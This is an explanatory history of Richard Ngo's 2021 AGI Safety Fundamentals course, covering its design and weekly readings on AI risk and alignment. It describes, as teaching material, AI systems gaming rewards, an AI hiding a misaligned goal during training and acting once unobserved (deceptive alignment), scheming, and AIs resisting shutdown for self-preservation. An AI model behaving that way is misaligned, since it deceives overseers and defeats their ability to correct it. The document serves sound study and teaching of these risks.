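# Richard Ngo's 2021 AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum

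## Why the course was made and how Ngo designed it

AGI Safety Fundamentals is a reading course on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the research meant to reduce them. Richard Ngo compiled its curriculum in 2021. EA Cambridge, an effective altruism group in Cambridge, England, ran the course online that year, with Dewi Erwan in charge. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Participants spent about two hours a week on the readings, then discussed them by video in groups of about five, each with a facilitator. When the course was being planned, Ngo was a doctoral student at Cambridge and had previously been a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind. By late 2021 he worked on the policy team at OpenAI.

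In this course, AGI means AI that performs about as well as humans, or better, across a wide range of tasks. In a March 2022 podcast interview, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo told Filan that this definition is not very precise because nobody yet understands what general intelligence is. He said some signs of it are coping with many different environments, learning a new task from a few examples, and acting coherently over weeks or months. A system built for one narrow job can rely on memorised rules of thumb, but he said memorising is not enough for any of these.

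Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Ngo told Filan that, to a first approximation, "aligned" means obedient. An aligned system in this sense follows the intention behind an instruction and then waits for the next one, whereas a misaligned system tries to gain power over the world for itself. He deliberately kept the definition modest because he was pessimistic about having to solve morality as well as alignment. In a later copy of the curriculum, Ngo also includes a 2018 definition by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which says an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He then asks participants whether "wants" should cover what people say, what they think, or what they would think after much longer reflection.

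Ngo told Filan that it is hard to get a machine to obey because engineers understand AI systems far less well than they understand aeroplanes or rockets. People set up the training process and let it run, and that process determines most of the system's design.

### The Cambridge reading group

In November 2020 Erwan and Ngo discussed the state of AI safety in Cambridge, where the only regular event was a reading group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. It was unclear whether newcomers needed to know any machine learning, and many came once, could not follow the conversation and did not return. The experienced members also got little out of it, because they kept explaining the same basic ideas. Even the regulars had large, random gaps in their knowledge. Ngo offered to put together a structured curriculum. The group's organiser, who later co-founded the education organisation BlueDot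 Impact with Erwan, remembered the original aim as an onboarding course for that one group.

The problem extended well beyond Cambridge. The same organiser recalled that beginners in 2020 were usually told either to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to talk to researchers. The forum mixed important texts with half-formed ideas, and beginners couldn't tell them apart. Conversations took up researchers' time and favoured people confident enough to ask an expert a basic question. Erwan compared the situation to a physicist urging everyone to work on quantum physics in a world without physics degrees.

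That picture is somewhat exaggerated. A reader who had started studying the subject in 2017 pointed out that several organisations already had public reading guides by then, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The reader acknowledged that too few people knew about them. A guide also doesn't give people anyone to discuss the readings with. Erwan thought this mattered most for neglected subjects, because people in most parts of the world have no peers nearby.

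Ngo also told Filan that few explanations of the alignment problem were short, accessible, compelling and aimed at people competent in machine learning. Of the two books people usually recommended, *Superintelligence* did not engage with machine learning, and *Human Compatible* spent little time on why anyone should expect the risks. Writing something better, he said, "just was nobody's job for a while". He attempted this in his 2020 report *AGI Safety from First Principles*, parts of which went into the course.

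### Three versions in one year

Ngo first wrote the curriculum for a small pilot, then revised it heavily for a much larger summer round and again in the autumn. He published the autumn version on 20 October 2021, the date given for it in *AI Governance Course*, the announcement of a sister course on AI policy.

Most copies now in circulation are later than any of these, so they may differ from the 2021 course. The best evidence of an earlier version is *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, which other people adapted from the Cambridge syllabus. It is undated, but it links to a podcast episode from 17 February 2021, when the pilot was already under way. It also still requires an essay on whether humans will build goal-directed agents, which Ngo had made optional by October. These details suggest that it was based on the summer version or one close to it. The list covers eight weeks, whereas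 the summer groups met for seven. The adapters seem to have split one week in two, since two successive weeks on how AI might cause a catastrophe share an introduction and a set of exercises.

Ngo kept editing the October version and said he would continue until shortly before the next round. The full curriculum document now online is labelled "archived". It is good evidence of how the course worked, but it includes texts from 2022, so it is not a reliable record of what people read in 2021.

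| Version | When | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot version | January to March 2021 | Recollections of the organisers and of a participant |
| Summer version | July and August 2021 | Erwan's account of the round; probably most of the readings, by way of *Technical AI Safety Reading List* |
| October version | Published 20 October 2021 for the round of January to March 2022 | Ngo's outline, with each week's key ideas and core readings; a later copy of the full curriculum |

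### A product for one kind of reader

Ngo explained his reasoning in the discussion below the October version. He thought people starting a project like this should first identify a specific group with a problem, then make the minimum viable product, the simplest thing that solves it for them. In designing the course, he wrote, he was "explicitly thinking about what would have helped my past self the most".

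Ngo expected the course to be most useful to people with technical backgrounds, such as mathematics, computer science or machine learning. He wanted it to be accessible to others too, so an optional opening week covered the basics of machine learning. The organisers grouped people with others who knew about as much as they did. This addressed what had gone wrong in the reading group, whose organiser later concluded that "a space for everyone is a space for no-one".

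Ngo and Erwan copied the format from effective altruism groups at universities, which already ran introductory seminars, called fellowships, with set readings and a facilitated weekly discussion. For each week, Ngo supplied a short statement of the key ideas, core and further readings, notes, discussion prompts, and two exercises from which participants chose one. Almost all the readings were existing texts. Ngo said this was because the university programmes worked that way and because he did not have time to write much new material.

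This last decision, which he seems to have made partly for lack of time, may have mattered more than any other. An earlier project, RAISE, had tried the opposite. A forum user called toonalfrink founded it, according to *Road To AI Safety Excellence*, a page named after the project. The field then had about 100 researchers, and RAISE was meant to bring in more through an online course with its own lectures and diplomas.

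RAISE's founder described its failure in *RAISE post-mortem*. More than 80 people volunteered to create content, but most did not show up consistently, so the project began paying people. It could fund about one full-time worker at a low wage, and never more than two months ahead. The founder spent nearly all their available time on overheads and had little left to review what the others produced. After about a year, the team moved into the EA Hotel, which provides cheap housing for people working on such projects. The team grew to about four full-time workers and soon had a first usable product. Then a major AI safety organisation stopped its experimental funding for RAISE, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, rejected an application. The funders said they shared the vision but did not think the core product was coming together. RAISE closed in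 June 2019 after about two years of work.

In a note added to the post-mortem in November 2021, the founder compared RAISE with the Cambridge course, which, the founder wrote, "promises to be successful". The founder concluded that the difference was mainly the course's use of existing materials, which made it "orders of magnitude easier" to produce. The founder had expected the difference to be money, time or more senior staff, and could not say why nobody around RAISE had thought of using existing materials. Ngo, whom the founder thanks in the post-mortem for his help, was just as puzzled that the idea had not occurred to him when the two discussed RAISE. His best guess was that in 2019 he was still working out his own view of AI safety and was not in the right mindset to teach it.

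I don't think that one choice explains the whole difference. RAISE began with a bachelor's student who had 10 to 15 hours a week to spare, and in the 2019 post-mortem the founder cited a lack of contacts and technical understanding among the lessons learned.

One respondent in the forum thread *Why were people skeptical about RAISE* had doubted the project because its team seemed to have no experience of alignment research, and so taught obvious things instead of useful ones. Choosing from other people's texts also requires judging which material is useful. Ngo was better placed than RAISE's team to do this because he had worked at DeepMind and written a long report on the subject.

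Relying on existing texts also limited what he could teach. A participant from the pilot told Ngo that the October readings on goals assumed AGI would have large-scale goals, whereas the pilot had introduced the participant to the idea that it might not. Ngo agreed that the question was important, but said the main obstacle was finding a satisfactory reading, and he was not totally happy with any he knew. He then settled on part of a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith and swapped it in.

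### Arguments first, proposals second

According to Ngo, the first half of the course broadly explores the motivations and arguments behind the field, and the second half covers proposals for technical solutions. In the October version, weeks 1 to 3 cover what AGI is, how it might acquire the wrong goals and how that could end in catastrophe. Weeks 4 to 6 cover technical research, and week 7 covers governance. Participants then spend several weeks on a project of their own.

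Ngo did not defend the order at length, but a remark he made to Filan on another subject gives a reason for it. He said that many disputes over which research is promising are really disputes about what the problem is. Someone who reads the proposals before learning about the problem has no way to judge them. The order also introduces terms before students need them. Week 5 of the October version is about breaking tasks into parts "for outer alignment", which week 2 explains as the problem of choosing a training score that captures what people want.

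Erwan noticed a drawback of this order. Participants spend their first weeks on readings that mostly argue for concern, before they have seen much of the research. Late in 2021, one of his open questions was whether a separate programme should explicitly weigh the arguments for and against the importance of AI safety, since this one introduced the arguments in favour.

### Two objections to having a course at all

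Some people already in the field saw no need for a course, because they had learned by working through the source material on their own and suspected that anyone serious could do the same. Looking back after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the reading group's organiser conceded much of this. The organiser agreed that a person willing to reason through the problem from scratch would probably make a good researcher, and that it made little sense to teach large numbers of people when they had few places to go next. An insider had similarly told the founder of RAISE that the field needed to grow in quality more than in quantity.

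The organiser's reply was mainly about time. Even very able people find it hard to build a curriculum for themselves, and they have the most other uses for their time. They may also miss the best texts when searching through forums. A field eventually needs many workers, and a public syllabus lets outsiders see what exists, so they can criticise it or notice what is missing. This is a fair answer to the claim that a course adds nothing, but it leaves open how selective the course should be. In late 2021, Erwan was still undecided about whether to admit many more people or concentrate on the most promising applicants.

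The other objection was that by teaching people to take AGI seriously as a powerful technology within reach, the course could inspire some of them to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. The organiser thought this caution was reasonable at the time, when few people had considered that AGI might be close, but replied that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety and were not just curious about what AGI could do. The organiser also argued that once ChatGPT had put AGI in the news, the course added little to the attention it was getting.

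Only the first of these was available in 2021, and it is rather weak. People applying to a safety course have an obvious reason to say they are interested in safety, and what they write on a form is not proof of where they will work later. Erwan reported that some participants had gone on to jobs at machine-learning labs, but did not say what they did there. The organiser admitted that the replies had not satisfied everyone, and had gone ahead believing that making the field easier to enter was worth the risk.

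## Weeks 0 to 3: the case that AGI could be dangerous

Weeks 1 to 3 of the October version build a single argument that AGI is possible and may arrive within decades, that current training methods could give it goals nobody intended, and that an AGI with such goals could cause a catastrophe.

### Week 0: an introduction to machine learning

Week 0 was optional, for people who did not know the basics or wanted to revise them. They attended a lecture and did group exercises instead of meeting in their discussion groups. Anyone new to statistics began with two ten-minute lessons on linear regression (fitting a line to data).

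The next reading was Ngo's *A Short Introduction to Machine Learning* (20 minutes), which explains deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, through its two main components. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Optimisation adjusts those numbers until the network does well at its task. Two videos by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown (20 minutes each) illustrate both ideas.

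The week ended with 40 minutes of a lecture by Hado van Hasselt on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, receives a score from a rule called the reward function, and gradually changes its behaviour to score higher. Engineers choose the reward function and the training tasks, but they do not write the system's goals into it directly, and most of week 2 builds on this.

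### Week 1: what AGI is and when it might come

The first reading in week 1 is Nate Soares's *Four Background Claims* (MIRI, 2015; 15 minutes), which sets out four premises behind MIRI's work and answers objections to each.

Soares first claims that humans have a general ability to solve problems. The economist Robin Hanson has defended versions of the opposite view, that the mind is a collection of special-purpose modules. If so, computers will keep getting better at single tasks without ever becoming general. Soares replies that people readily master subjects their ancestors never encountered.

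His second claim is that AI could become much more intelligent than humans. Some people think intelligence is too complicated for anyone to program for centuries. Soares answers that the human genus split from its relatives only 2.8 million years ago, which gave evolution little time to add anything very complicated. Others think humans are already near the physical limit of intelligence. He replies that physics seems to allow a simulation of a human brain running thousands of times faster than a real one.

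The third claim is that highly intelligent AI would shape the future. Soares accepts the objection that an AI in a competitive economy would have to trade with people, but only for as long as trading gets it more than taking what it needs. The claim therefore depends on whether an AI could gain a decisive technological or strategic advantage. Soares expects that it could, though he calls this the most uncertain of his four claims.

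Finally, Soares claims that such an AI would not be beneficial by default. It might understand exactly what people want and still not act on it. An AI with the goal of curing cancer would change that goal only if it predicted that the change would help cure cancer.

Soares also writes that computers do exactly what people program them to do, which fits badly with the rest of the course. The claim is true of step-by-step instructions, but nobody programs a goal into a neural network that way. In week 2, the worry is that training might produce a different goal from the one the engineers intended.

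The claims are also very general. The forum essay *A critique of Soares' "4 background claims"* shows how someone can agree with some of them and still expect a different future, or be less certain about it.

The second reading is the opening of *AGI safety from first principles* (20 minutes), where Ngo distinguishes two ways of building AI. In the task-based approach, engineers optimise a system for each task. He compares this to electricity, a powerful and general technology that people still had to adapt to each use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system generalises from earlier experience, so it can take on new tasks with little or no specific training. The second kind matters more for the course because it could have abilities that nobody deliberately trained.

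The next reading is *The Bitter Lesson* (15 minutes), an essay in which the AI pioneer Rich Sutton argues from the history of AI that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Ngo thinks this matters for safety because these methods rely less on human design than earlier ones did, so people might build an AGI and know very little about how it thinks.

The last reading, Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (30 minutes), summarises a long report by Ajeya Cotra on when AI might be able to automate scientific and technological progress. Cotra's method, called "biological anchors", works as follows:

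1. Estimate how large a neural network would need to be. The report assumes about ten times the size of a human brain, in case digital brains are less efficient.
2. Estimate the cost of training it on the hardest tasks people do. A system learns from a huge number of attempts, and attempts at a task that takes days cost far more than attempts at one that takes a second.
3. Project how quickly computing will get cheaper and how much AI developers will be able to spend, up to $1 trillion and beyond.
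4. Find the date when the budget covers the cost.

In 2021, this training would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Allowing for uncertainty at each step, Cotra's report gives a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

Technical reviewers objected most to the second step. Writing an essay takes hours, but an AI can learn to do it by practising one sentence at a time, which takes much less computing power. It was unclear whether scientific research could be split up in the same way. The method also assumes that computing power is the main obstacle, but setting up so many useful attempts might be harder than supplying the computing power to run them.

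Karnofsky thought the report was more likely to put the date too late than too early. In a follow-up for sceptics, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting rough limits. The method supports the claim that AGI could plausibly arrive this century better than it supports any particular year.

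By 2026, teaching on this question drew more directly on what AI systems could do. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), covers capability trends and "time-horizon" forecasting, which is based on the length of tasks AI can complete.

In the later copy of the curriculum, Ngo asks groups not to spend too much of their discussion on when AGI will arrive, because most of the course does not depend on the date.

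### Week 2: how AGI could acquire the wrong goals

Suppose a company trains an AI to run its greenhouses because it wants more ripe tomatoes. The reward function gives the AI a point for every red tomato a camera counts. The AI learns that turning on red lamps makes the camera count green tomatoes too. It gets a high score without producing any more ripe tomatoes than before.

This is a failure of outer alignment, because the reward function did not capture what the company wanted. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues collected real cases in *Specification Gaming* (2020; 15 minutes). In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead. The cases are simple, but they show that such failures happen in practice.

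Now suppose the company fixes the problem by rewarding the AI for the weight of ripe tomatoes its staff pick. All the training greenhouses are in a cold country, where warmer greenhouses always produce more. The AI could learn to value either tomatoes or warmth, since both goals earn the same score. When the company installs it in a hot country, an AI that values warmth closes the vents and kills the plants.

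This time the reward function was right but the learned goal was wrong, which is a failure of inner alignment. Evan Hubinger and colleagues describe the problem in the introduction to *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019; 30 minutes). They worry mainly about a trained system that is itself an optimiser, one that searches possible plans for those that score well on its own objective. Training selects systems that behave well on the training tasks, and more than one objective can produce that behaviour. Ngo later added that a system does not consult its reward function while carrying out a task. He compared this to human evolution, which selected for having descendants but left people caring directly about other things.

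The next reading, chapter 7 of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (45 minutes), explains why a mistake in the greenhouse AI's goal might become dangerous. Whether the AI values tomatoes or warmth, it can get more of what it values if it has more money and greenhouses and nobody switches it off. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, improving one's own thinking, better technology and more resources.

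Bostrom's conclusion applies only to an AI that plans how to achieve its goals, and whose goals are large enough for power to help. A system whose only goal is to keep one greenhouse warm until Friday, for example, has little use for money or political power. The pilot participant found this step in the argument missing from the October readings.

### The missing argument about large-scale goals

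The participant's comment began with an essay by the researcher Rohin Shah, *Will Humans Build Goal-Directed Agents?*, which Ngo had made optional. The participant had not found the essay very convincing and did not object to the change, but none of the remaining core readings for week 2 questioned whether AGI would have large-scale goals.

Before the pilot, the participant had reasoned that AI training involves an objective, so a superintelligent AI would reshape the world to satisfy it. They thought popular introductions by the blog *Wait But Why* and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, relied on the same assumption. They changed their mind because of the chapter on goals and agency in Ngo's own report, which participants read in the pilot. They suggested raising the question in the readings or the key ideas.

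Ngo first thought his own report might come closest to what he wanted, but chose two sections of Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021; 25 minutes) instead. Carlsmith worries about AI that makes plans and understands how having power would affect those plans. He gives three reasons to expect people to build it: such systems would be useful, the best training methods might produce them, and planning might emerge in any sufficiently sophisticated system.

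This filled the gap, but only from one side. Ngo's own chapter gives more space to the doubts. He lists six abilities that make a system goal-directed:

- understanding that it is part of the world and affects it
- considering many possible plans
- choosing between plans by their outcomes
- caring about effects that are far away or far in the future
- working consistently towards one plan
- changing the plan when circumstances change

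A system can have some of these traits without the others. Ngo thought an AI would develop them only if training favoured them, not simply by becoming more intelligent. An AI trained mostly to answer questions might outperform every human expert and have none of the traits.

He also gave reasons why an AI might develop large-scale goals. An AI that can pursue a goal in ways nobody trained it to is more useful, so developers have a commercial motive to build one. Small-scale training might also fail to prevent large-scale goals. Evolution never selected people for caring about events centuries away or on the other side of the world, yet some people devote their lives to them. These arguments make large-scale goals plausible but don't show that they are inevitable, which was the participant's point.

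### Week 3: how a catastrophe might happen

Week 3 begins with two threat models, or accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to catastrophe, from Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019; 20 minutes). The first starts with outer misalignment. People hand more and more decisions to AI systems that are good at improving whatever is easy to measure, such as profits or the number of reported crimes, which can fall because fewer people report them. People gradually lose the ability to steer society towards what they care about, even though no AI rebels.

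In the second threat model, which starts with inner misalignment, some systems learn to seek influence because it helps them do well in training. They behave well only while people can still correct them. In one exercise, participants consider what prevents profit-seeking companies from behaving catastrophically, and which of those safeguards would also work on influence-seeking AI. This exercise appears in both the adapted reading list and the later copy of the curriculum, so the October version probably had it too.

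In the assigned pages of *Intelligence Explosion* (2012; 15 minutes), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon give a reason why people might not be able to respond in time. An AI that is good at AI research could improve itself, then use its better abilities to improve itself further, and progress could become extremely fast.

The longest reading of the week is the section on deceptive alignment from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (45 minutes). The greenhouse AI could be deceptively aligned if it values warmth and also understands that it is in training. If it overheats the plants, the company will retrain it, and it may no longer value warmth afterwards. So it keeps each greenhouse at the ideal temperature for tomatoes until it runs all of them and nobody is checking, and then it turns up the heat.

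Hubinger and colleagues call a system deceptively aligned when it behaves well in training to protect a different goal. They say the system must care about what happens after the current round of training, understand that training could change its goals, and expect that threat to end. If all three conditions hold, good behaviour in training is no longer reliable evidence of a good goal. More testing of the same kind would not help, because an aligned AI and a deceptive one would both pass.

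In 2021 the argument was almost entirely theoretical. The *Week 3* page of the 2026 MIT course lists experiments that bear on it. A 2024 study by Apollo Research found that advanced models were capable of scheming in pursuit of a goal in their instructions. In a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, training on a narrow task made language models misbehave more broadly. These experiments make it more credible that models can deceive and that training can change their behaviour in unintended ways, but they do not establish that ordinary training gives a model a lasting goal that it hides.

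### Where a sceptic could stop

Some steps in these weeks don't depend on the ones before them. Outer and inner misalignment are separate ways of ending up with a bad goal, so solving one does not remove the other. The argument also doesn't depend on Cotra's dates or on an intelligence explosion. In his later introduction to week 3, Ngo pointed out that either of Christiano's scenarios could lead to catastrophe before an explosion began.

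Someone who agrees with Hanson can reject the argument in week 1, because if no AI ever becomes general, the later weeks are about something that will never exist. But this requires the strong prediction that a whole class of technology will never work.

It is easier to doubt that AI will have large-scale goals, and that doubt still undermines much of the case. Without such goals, an AI has little reason to seek power or to deceive its trainers for the sake of the distant future. That rules out most of instrumental convergence, deceptive alignment and Christiano's second scenario. His first scenario is still possible, because it only requires people to give control to systems that pursue the wrong measures. Ngo's report also allows that people might hand power to an AI that doesn't seek it, but mostly sets that case aside.

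A third sceptic might accept that some AIs will have bad goals and want power, but doubt that they could get it. This is the claim Soares found most uncertain. The greenhouse AI might want to control the electricity grid and fail. The October readings describe two ways an AI might succeed. It could improve itself rapidly in an intelligence explosion, which requires each improvement to make the next one easy enough, or it could deceive people, which requires keeping its goal hidden from those who are looking for it.

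### What changed before and after October

*Technical AI Safety Reading List* gives a rough idea of what came before. It has no week 0, but Ngo opened the summer round with a talk on machine learning, so the course may have included things the list leaves out. Whoever adapted the list may also have removed or replaced other material.

The inclusion of Shah's essay is the only difference in the list's core readings for these weeks that has clear independent support, which comes from the pilot participant's comment. The list also makes *Specification Gaming* optional, has no core reading on when AGI might arrive, and requires an essay on catastrophes involving many AI systems and organisations. These other differences could come from the summer version or from the adapter.

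Participants could also go beyond the main argument. The optional readings for week 1 include a summary of Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which treats advanced AI as a collection of services more than as a single agent. In a week 2 exercise, participants consider whether the examples of specification gaming are failures of outer alignment, inner alignment or both.

By late 2022, Ngo had replaced several of the October readings with newer work on machine learning. In week 2, a paper by Langosco and colleagues replaced the introduction by Hubinger and colleagues, whose terms some summer participants had still found confusing. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a video game where a coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. This example shows the greenhouse problem in a real system and is much easier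 to understand than an abstract account of learned objectives.

The Carlsmith reading also became optional, and Ngo's 2022 paper on alignment and deep learning became a core reading. In week 3, he replaced the section on deceptive alignment with a shorter post by Jacob Steinhardt and added the chapter on control from his 2020 report. Week 0 gained a demonstration of OpenAI's Codex writing a computer game, and week 1 a post by Steinhardt on how larger AI systems develop abilities that are hard to predict.

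The new selection also fit the schedule better. The October core readings had estimated times of 115 minutes in week 2 and 110 in week 3, which left almost none of the planned two hours for an exercise. The estimates for the late 2022 readings were 90 and 100 minutes, partly because Ngo cut his estimate for Bostrom's chapter from 45 minutes to 25.

*Specification Gaming* has stayed in use longer than most of the other readings. It is still a core reading on the *Week 2* page of the 2026 MIT course, while the *Week 4* page lists Bostrom's original paper on instrumental convergence and a text by Carlsmith only as recommended reading.

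### Christiano's map of solutions

Ngo ended his introduction to week 3 by asking how people might prevent these catastrophes, and assigned *AI Alignment Landscape* (2020; 30 minutes), a talk in which Christiano maps the kinds of work that could help AI go well. Christiano uses "alignment tax" to mean what developers give up by building an aligned AI instead of a misaligned one. People can persuade developers to accept this tax or do technical research to reduce it. Two branches of the technical research, learning from a teacher and building a better teacher, became the subjects of weeks 4 and 5.

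## Weeks 4 to 8: technical proposals, governance and projects

In weeks 4 and 5 of the October version, participants study ways to train AI on human judgement of the kind the growers at the greenhouse company have. The growers can recognise good work even if they could not write down a rule for it.

### Week 4: learning from humans

The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which Sergey Levine explains in a recorded lecture (2021; 20 minutes). The company records what a grower sees and does, then trains a network to predict the grower's action in each situation. But small mistakes add up. If the AI opens a vent slightly too far, the greenhouse gets colder than the grower ever let it get, and the recordings don't show what to do next. An AI that copies a grower is also unlikely to become much better than the grower.

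Reward modelling requires people only to recognise good behaviour, not to demonstrate it. In *Deep RL from Human Preferences* (2017; 15 minutes), Paul Christiano and colleagues had a person watch two short clips of an AI's behaviour and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to assign rewards that would explain these choices. The AI then trained on those rewards while the person kept comparing new clips.

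Let A and B be the total rewards that the model assigns to the first and second clips. The model's predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is:

exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B))

exp(A) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power A. If the totals are 2 and 1, exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the chance that the person picks the first clip is 7.39 divided by 10.11, or 73%. Equal totals give 50%, and totals of 5 and 1 give 98%. Only the gap between the totals matters, so 12 and 11 also give 73%. If the person picks the second clip, training adjusts the model to make that choice more probable.

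A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, without anyone writing a reward function for backflips. But another robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward model had learned what looked good to the person watching, which is not always what the person wants.

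Nisan Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language in *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020; 25 minutes). People preferred their model's summaries of Reddit posts to the ones the posts' authors wrote. But when the researchers trained the model too hard on the reward model's scores, the scores kept rising while the summaries got worse.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from their behaviour. If a grower pays for heating on cold nights but not on mild ones, the AI might infer how much the grower values healthy plants compared with money. Many goals can explain the same behaviour, though. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no action could then be a mistake. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed rules of thumb for choosing between the possible goals. They also adapted the method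 to cases where the observer has only some recordings of an expert's behaviour, which is the usual situation in practice.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a cooperative variant in 2016. The person and the AI act in a shared environment and both want to achieve the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is. The person's best strategy is often to teach the AI. For example, a grower might first pick a few borderline tomatoes to show the AI which ones count as ripe. Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that he regards this as a formal version of a broad class of "assistance games". The required reading on this subject in the adapted reading list, *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, is a summary of assistance games.

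One of Hadfield-Menell's examples, the off-switch game, relates directly to Bostrom's worry that an AI will resist being switched off. Suppose the greenhouse AI has a plan that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the company and a 40% chance of costing it 10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If the AI first gives a grower who knows whether the plan is good the chance to stop it, the average rises to 6. An AI that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to let them switch it off. But if the grower makes the right decision less than 60% of the time, the AI does better by ignoring the grower.

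Ngo wrote that each of the week's techniques improves on standard reinforcement learning in some ways but has weaknesses that stop it from solving the whole alignment problem. In the later copy, Ngo describes a trade-off between power and alignment. Behavioural cloning gives an AI the fewest incentives to misbehave, but it is the hardest to extend beyond human ability. Reward modelling can reward good ideas that no person would have had, but also manipulation. The inverse methods might work even on tasks people cannot judge, but only with an implausibly accurate account of human irrationality.

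Ngo revised this note after a reader pointed out that it was ambiguous about deception. The new wording distinguishes deliberate deception, which he thought was probably beyond the agents of the time, from simpler behaviour with a similar effect, such as the robot's misplaced hand.

The adapted list includes an optional paper on why it is hard to infer people's preferences from their actions when people can be irrational. A person who buys cigarettes may want to smoke, or may want to quit but lack self-control. Many combinations of preferences and biases fit the same actions, and the simplest combination is not necessarily the true one. In one of the list's exercises, participants imagine using reward modelling to train an AI to build a castle in Minecraft and consider what would go wrong.

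Reward modelling became standard practice, and courses began to treat it as part of the problem. *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025) lists *Deep RL from Human Preferences* in its opening week, under reward misspecification and deception, and notes that developers train leading AI systems using variants of the method. Participants in the 2026 MIT course assess how the method helps "somewhat" and what gaps it leaves, according to the course's *Week 2* page.

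### Week 5: breaking tasks into parts people can check

Both cloning and reward modelling fail when a task is too hard for people to do or judge. For example, nobody can compare two 50-year plans for a national power grid by watching short clips. The week 5 proposals divide a hard task into parts that people can check, then use the week 4 methods on each part, so week 5 has to come after week 4.

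Its main example is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021; 45 minutes), in which Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. To judge a summary of a novel properly, a person would first have to spend many hours reading the novel. The method avoids this as follows:

1. Split the book into passages short enough for the model to handle.
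2. Have the model summarise each passage. To train it, people write example summaries for it to copy and compare pairs of its own summaries, having read only the passage in question.
3. Join several neighbouring summaries together and have the model summarise the result in the same way.
4. Repeat until one summary remains.

If a book has 100 passages and the model combines ten summaries at a time, it writes 100 summaries, then ten, then one. A person checking the last step reads ten short texts instead of the whole book. Ngo presents this as reward modelling applied recursively, because the AI's work on the smaller tasks helps people judge its work on the larger one. In the study notes *Week 5*, one reader of the course adds that people can trace how the model arrived at a summary, which makes subtle problems easier to find.

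People who had read the books scored about 5% of the best model's summaries as high as the average summary written by a person. Most were clearly worse, and many read like lists of events. The method causes some of this. A detail in chapter 2 may seem trivial until the murderer is revealed in chapter 30, and by then the model may have left it out. Someone checking only the final step would have no way to notice the omission.

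Wu's method is one case of iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it up and giving the parts to several copies of an AI. Together they can do more than the person or the AI could alone. Researchers then train a new AI to give those answers directly, and the person uses copies of that AI to tackle harder questions. Ajeya Cotra compares this to the Go-playing system AlphaGo, which searched possible moves to find better ones than its network first suggested, then trained the network to suggest those moves immediately.

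In *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018; 40 minutes), Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. Their systems learned to solve the problems without seeing correct answers to the hard questions. This result is encouraging, but these problems are easy to split into parts, and it is much less clear whether a person could divide up scientific research so that each helper can do its part without seeing the rest. An exercise in the adapted list explores this doubt. A large team can run a factory far better than any one person, so participants look for a task where a team has much less of an advantage and explain why.

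The third proposal is debate, from Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei (2018; 15 minutes for the blog post). Two AIs argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. A judge who could not have found the answer alone might still recognize a flaw once an opponent points it out. In their experiment, the judge was a network that identified a handwritten digit from a few pixels. It was right 59% of the time with six pixels chosen at random, and 89% of the time when two AIs took turns revealing pixels to support rival answers.

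Debate works only if it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one. Ngo noted that the rules are stricter than in human debates, since a debater is supposed to lose for making a single false statement. By late 2022 he had added a core reading on how a dishonest debater can get around this rule by building an argument with so many steps that neither side can find the mistake, even when the honest side knows there must be one. In the worst case, the judge would have to check an impossibly large number of claims.

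In the later copy, Ngo says that the week 5 methods have been tested less on real problems than those of week 4, but that there are stronger reasons to expect them to work on much more capable AI. He says no known technique has both advantages. The week 5 methods also improve only the teacher. A deceptively aligned AI could satisfy even a perfect teacher, so inner alignment remains unsolved.

OpenAI published the book example in September 2021, after the summer discussions had ended, so it was new in October. The adapted list instead requires parts of an overview of 11 safety proposals and Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*. HCH is an imaginary limit of amplification in which a person answers questions with help from copies of themselves, each copy has its own copies to help it, and so on without end.

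Later courses kept the subject under the name "scalable oversight". BlueDot Impact's *Task decomposition for scalable oversight* defines this as overseeing AI on tasks too complicated for one person to evaluate. The spring 2025 curriculum still includes debate in its core readings, but the main text on splitting up questions is optional.

### Week 6: interpretability and mathematical foundations

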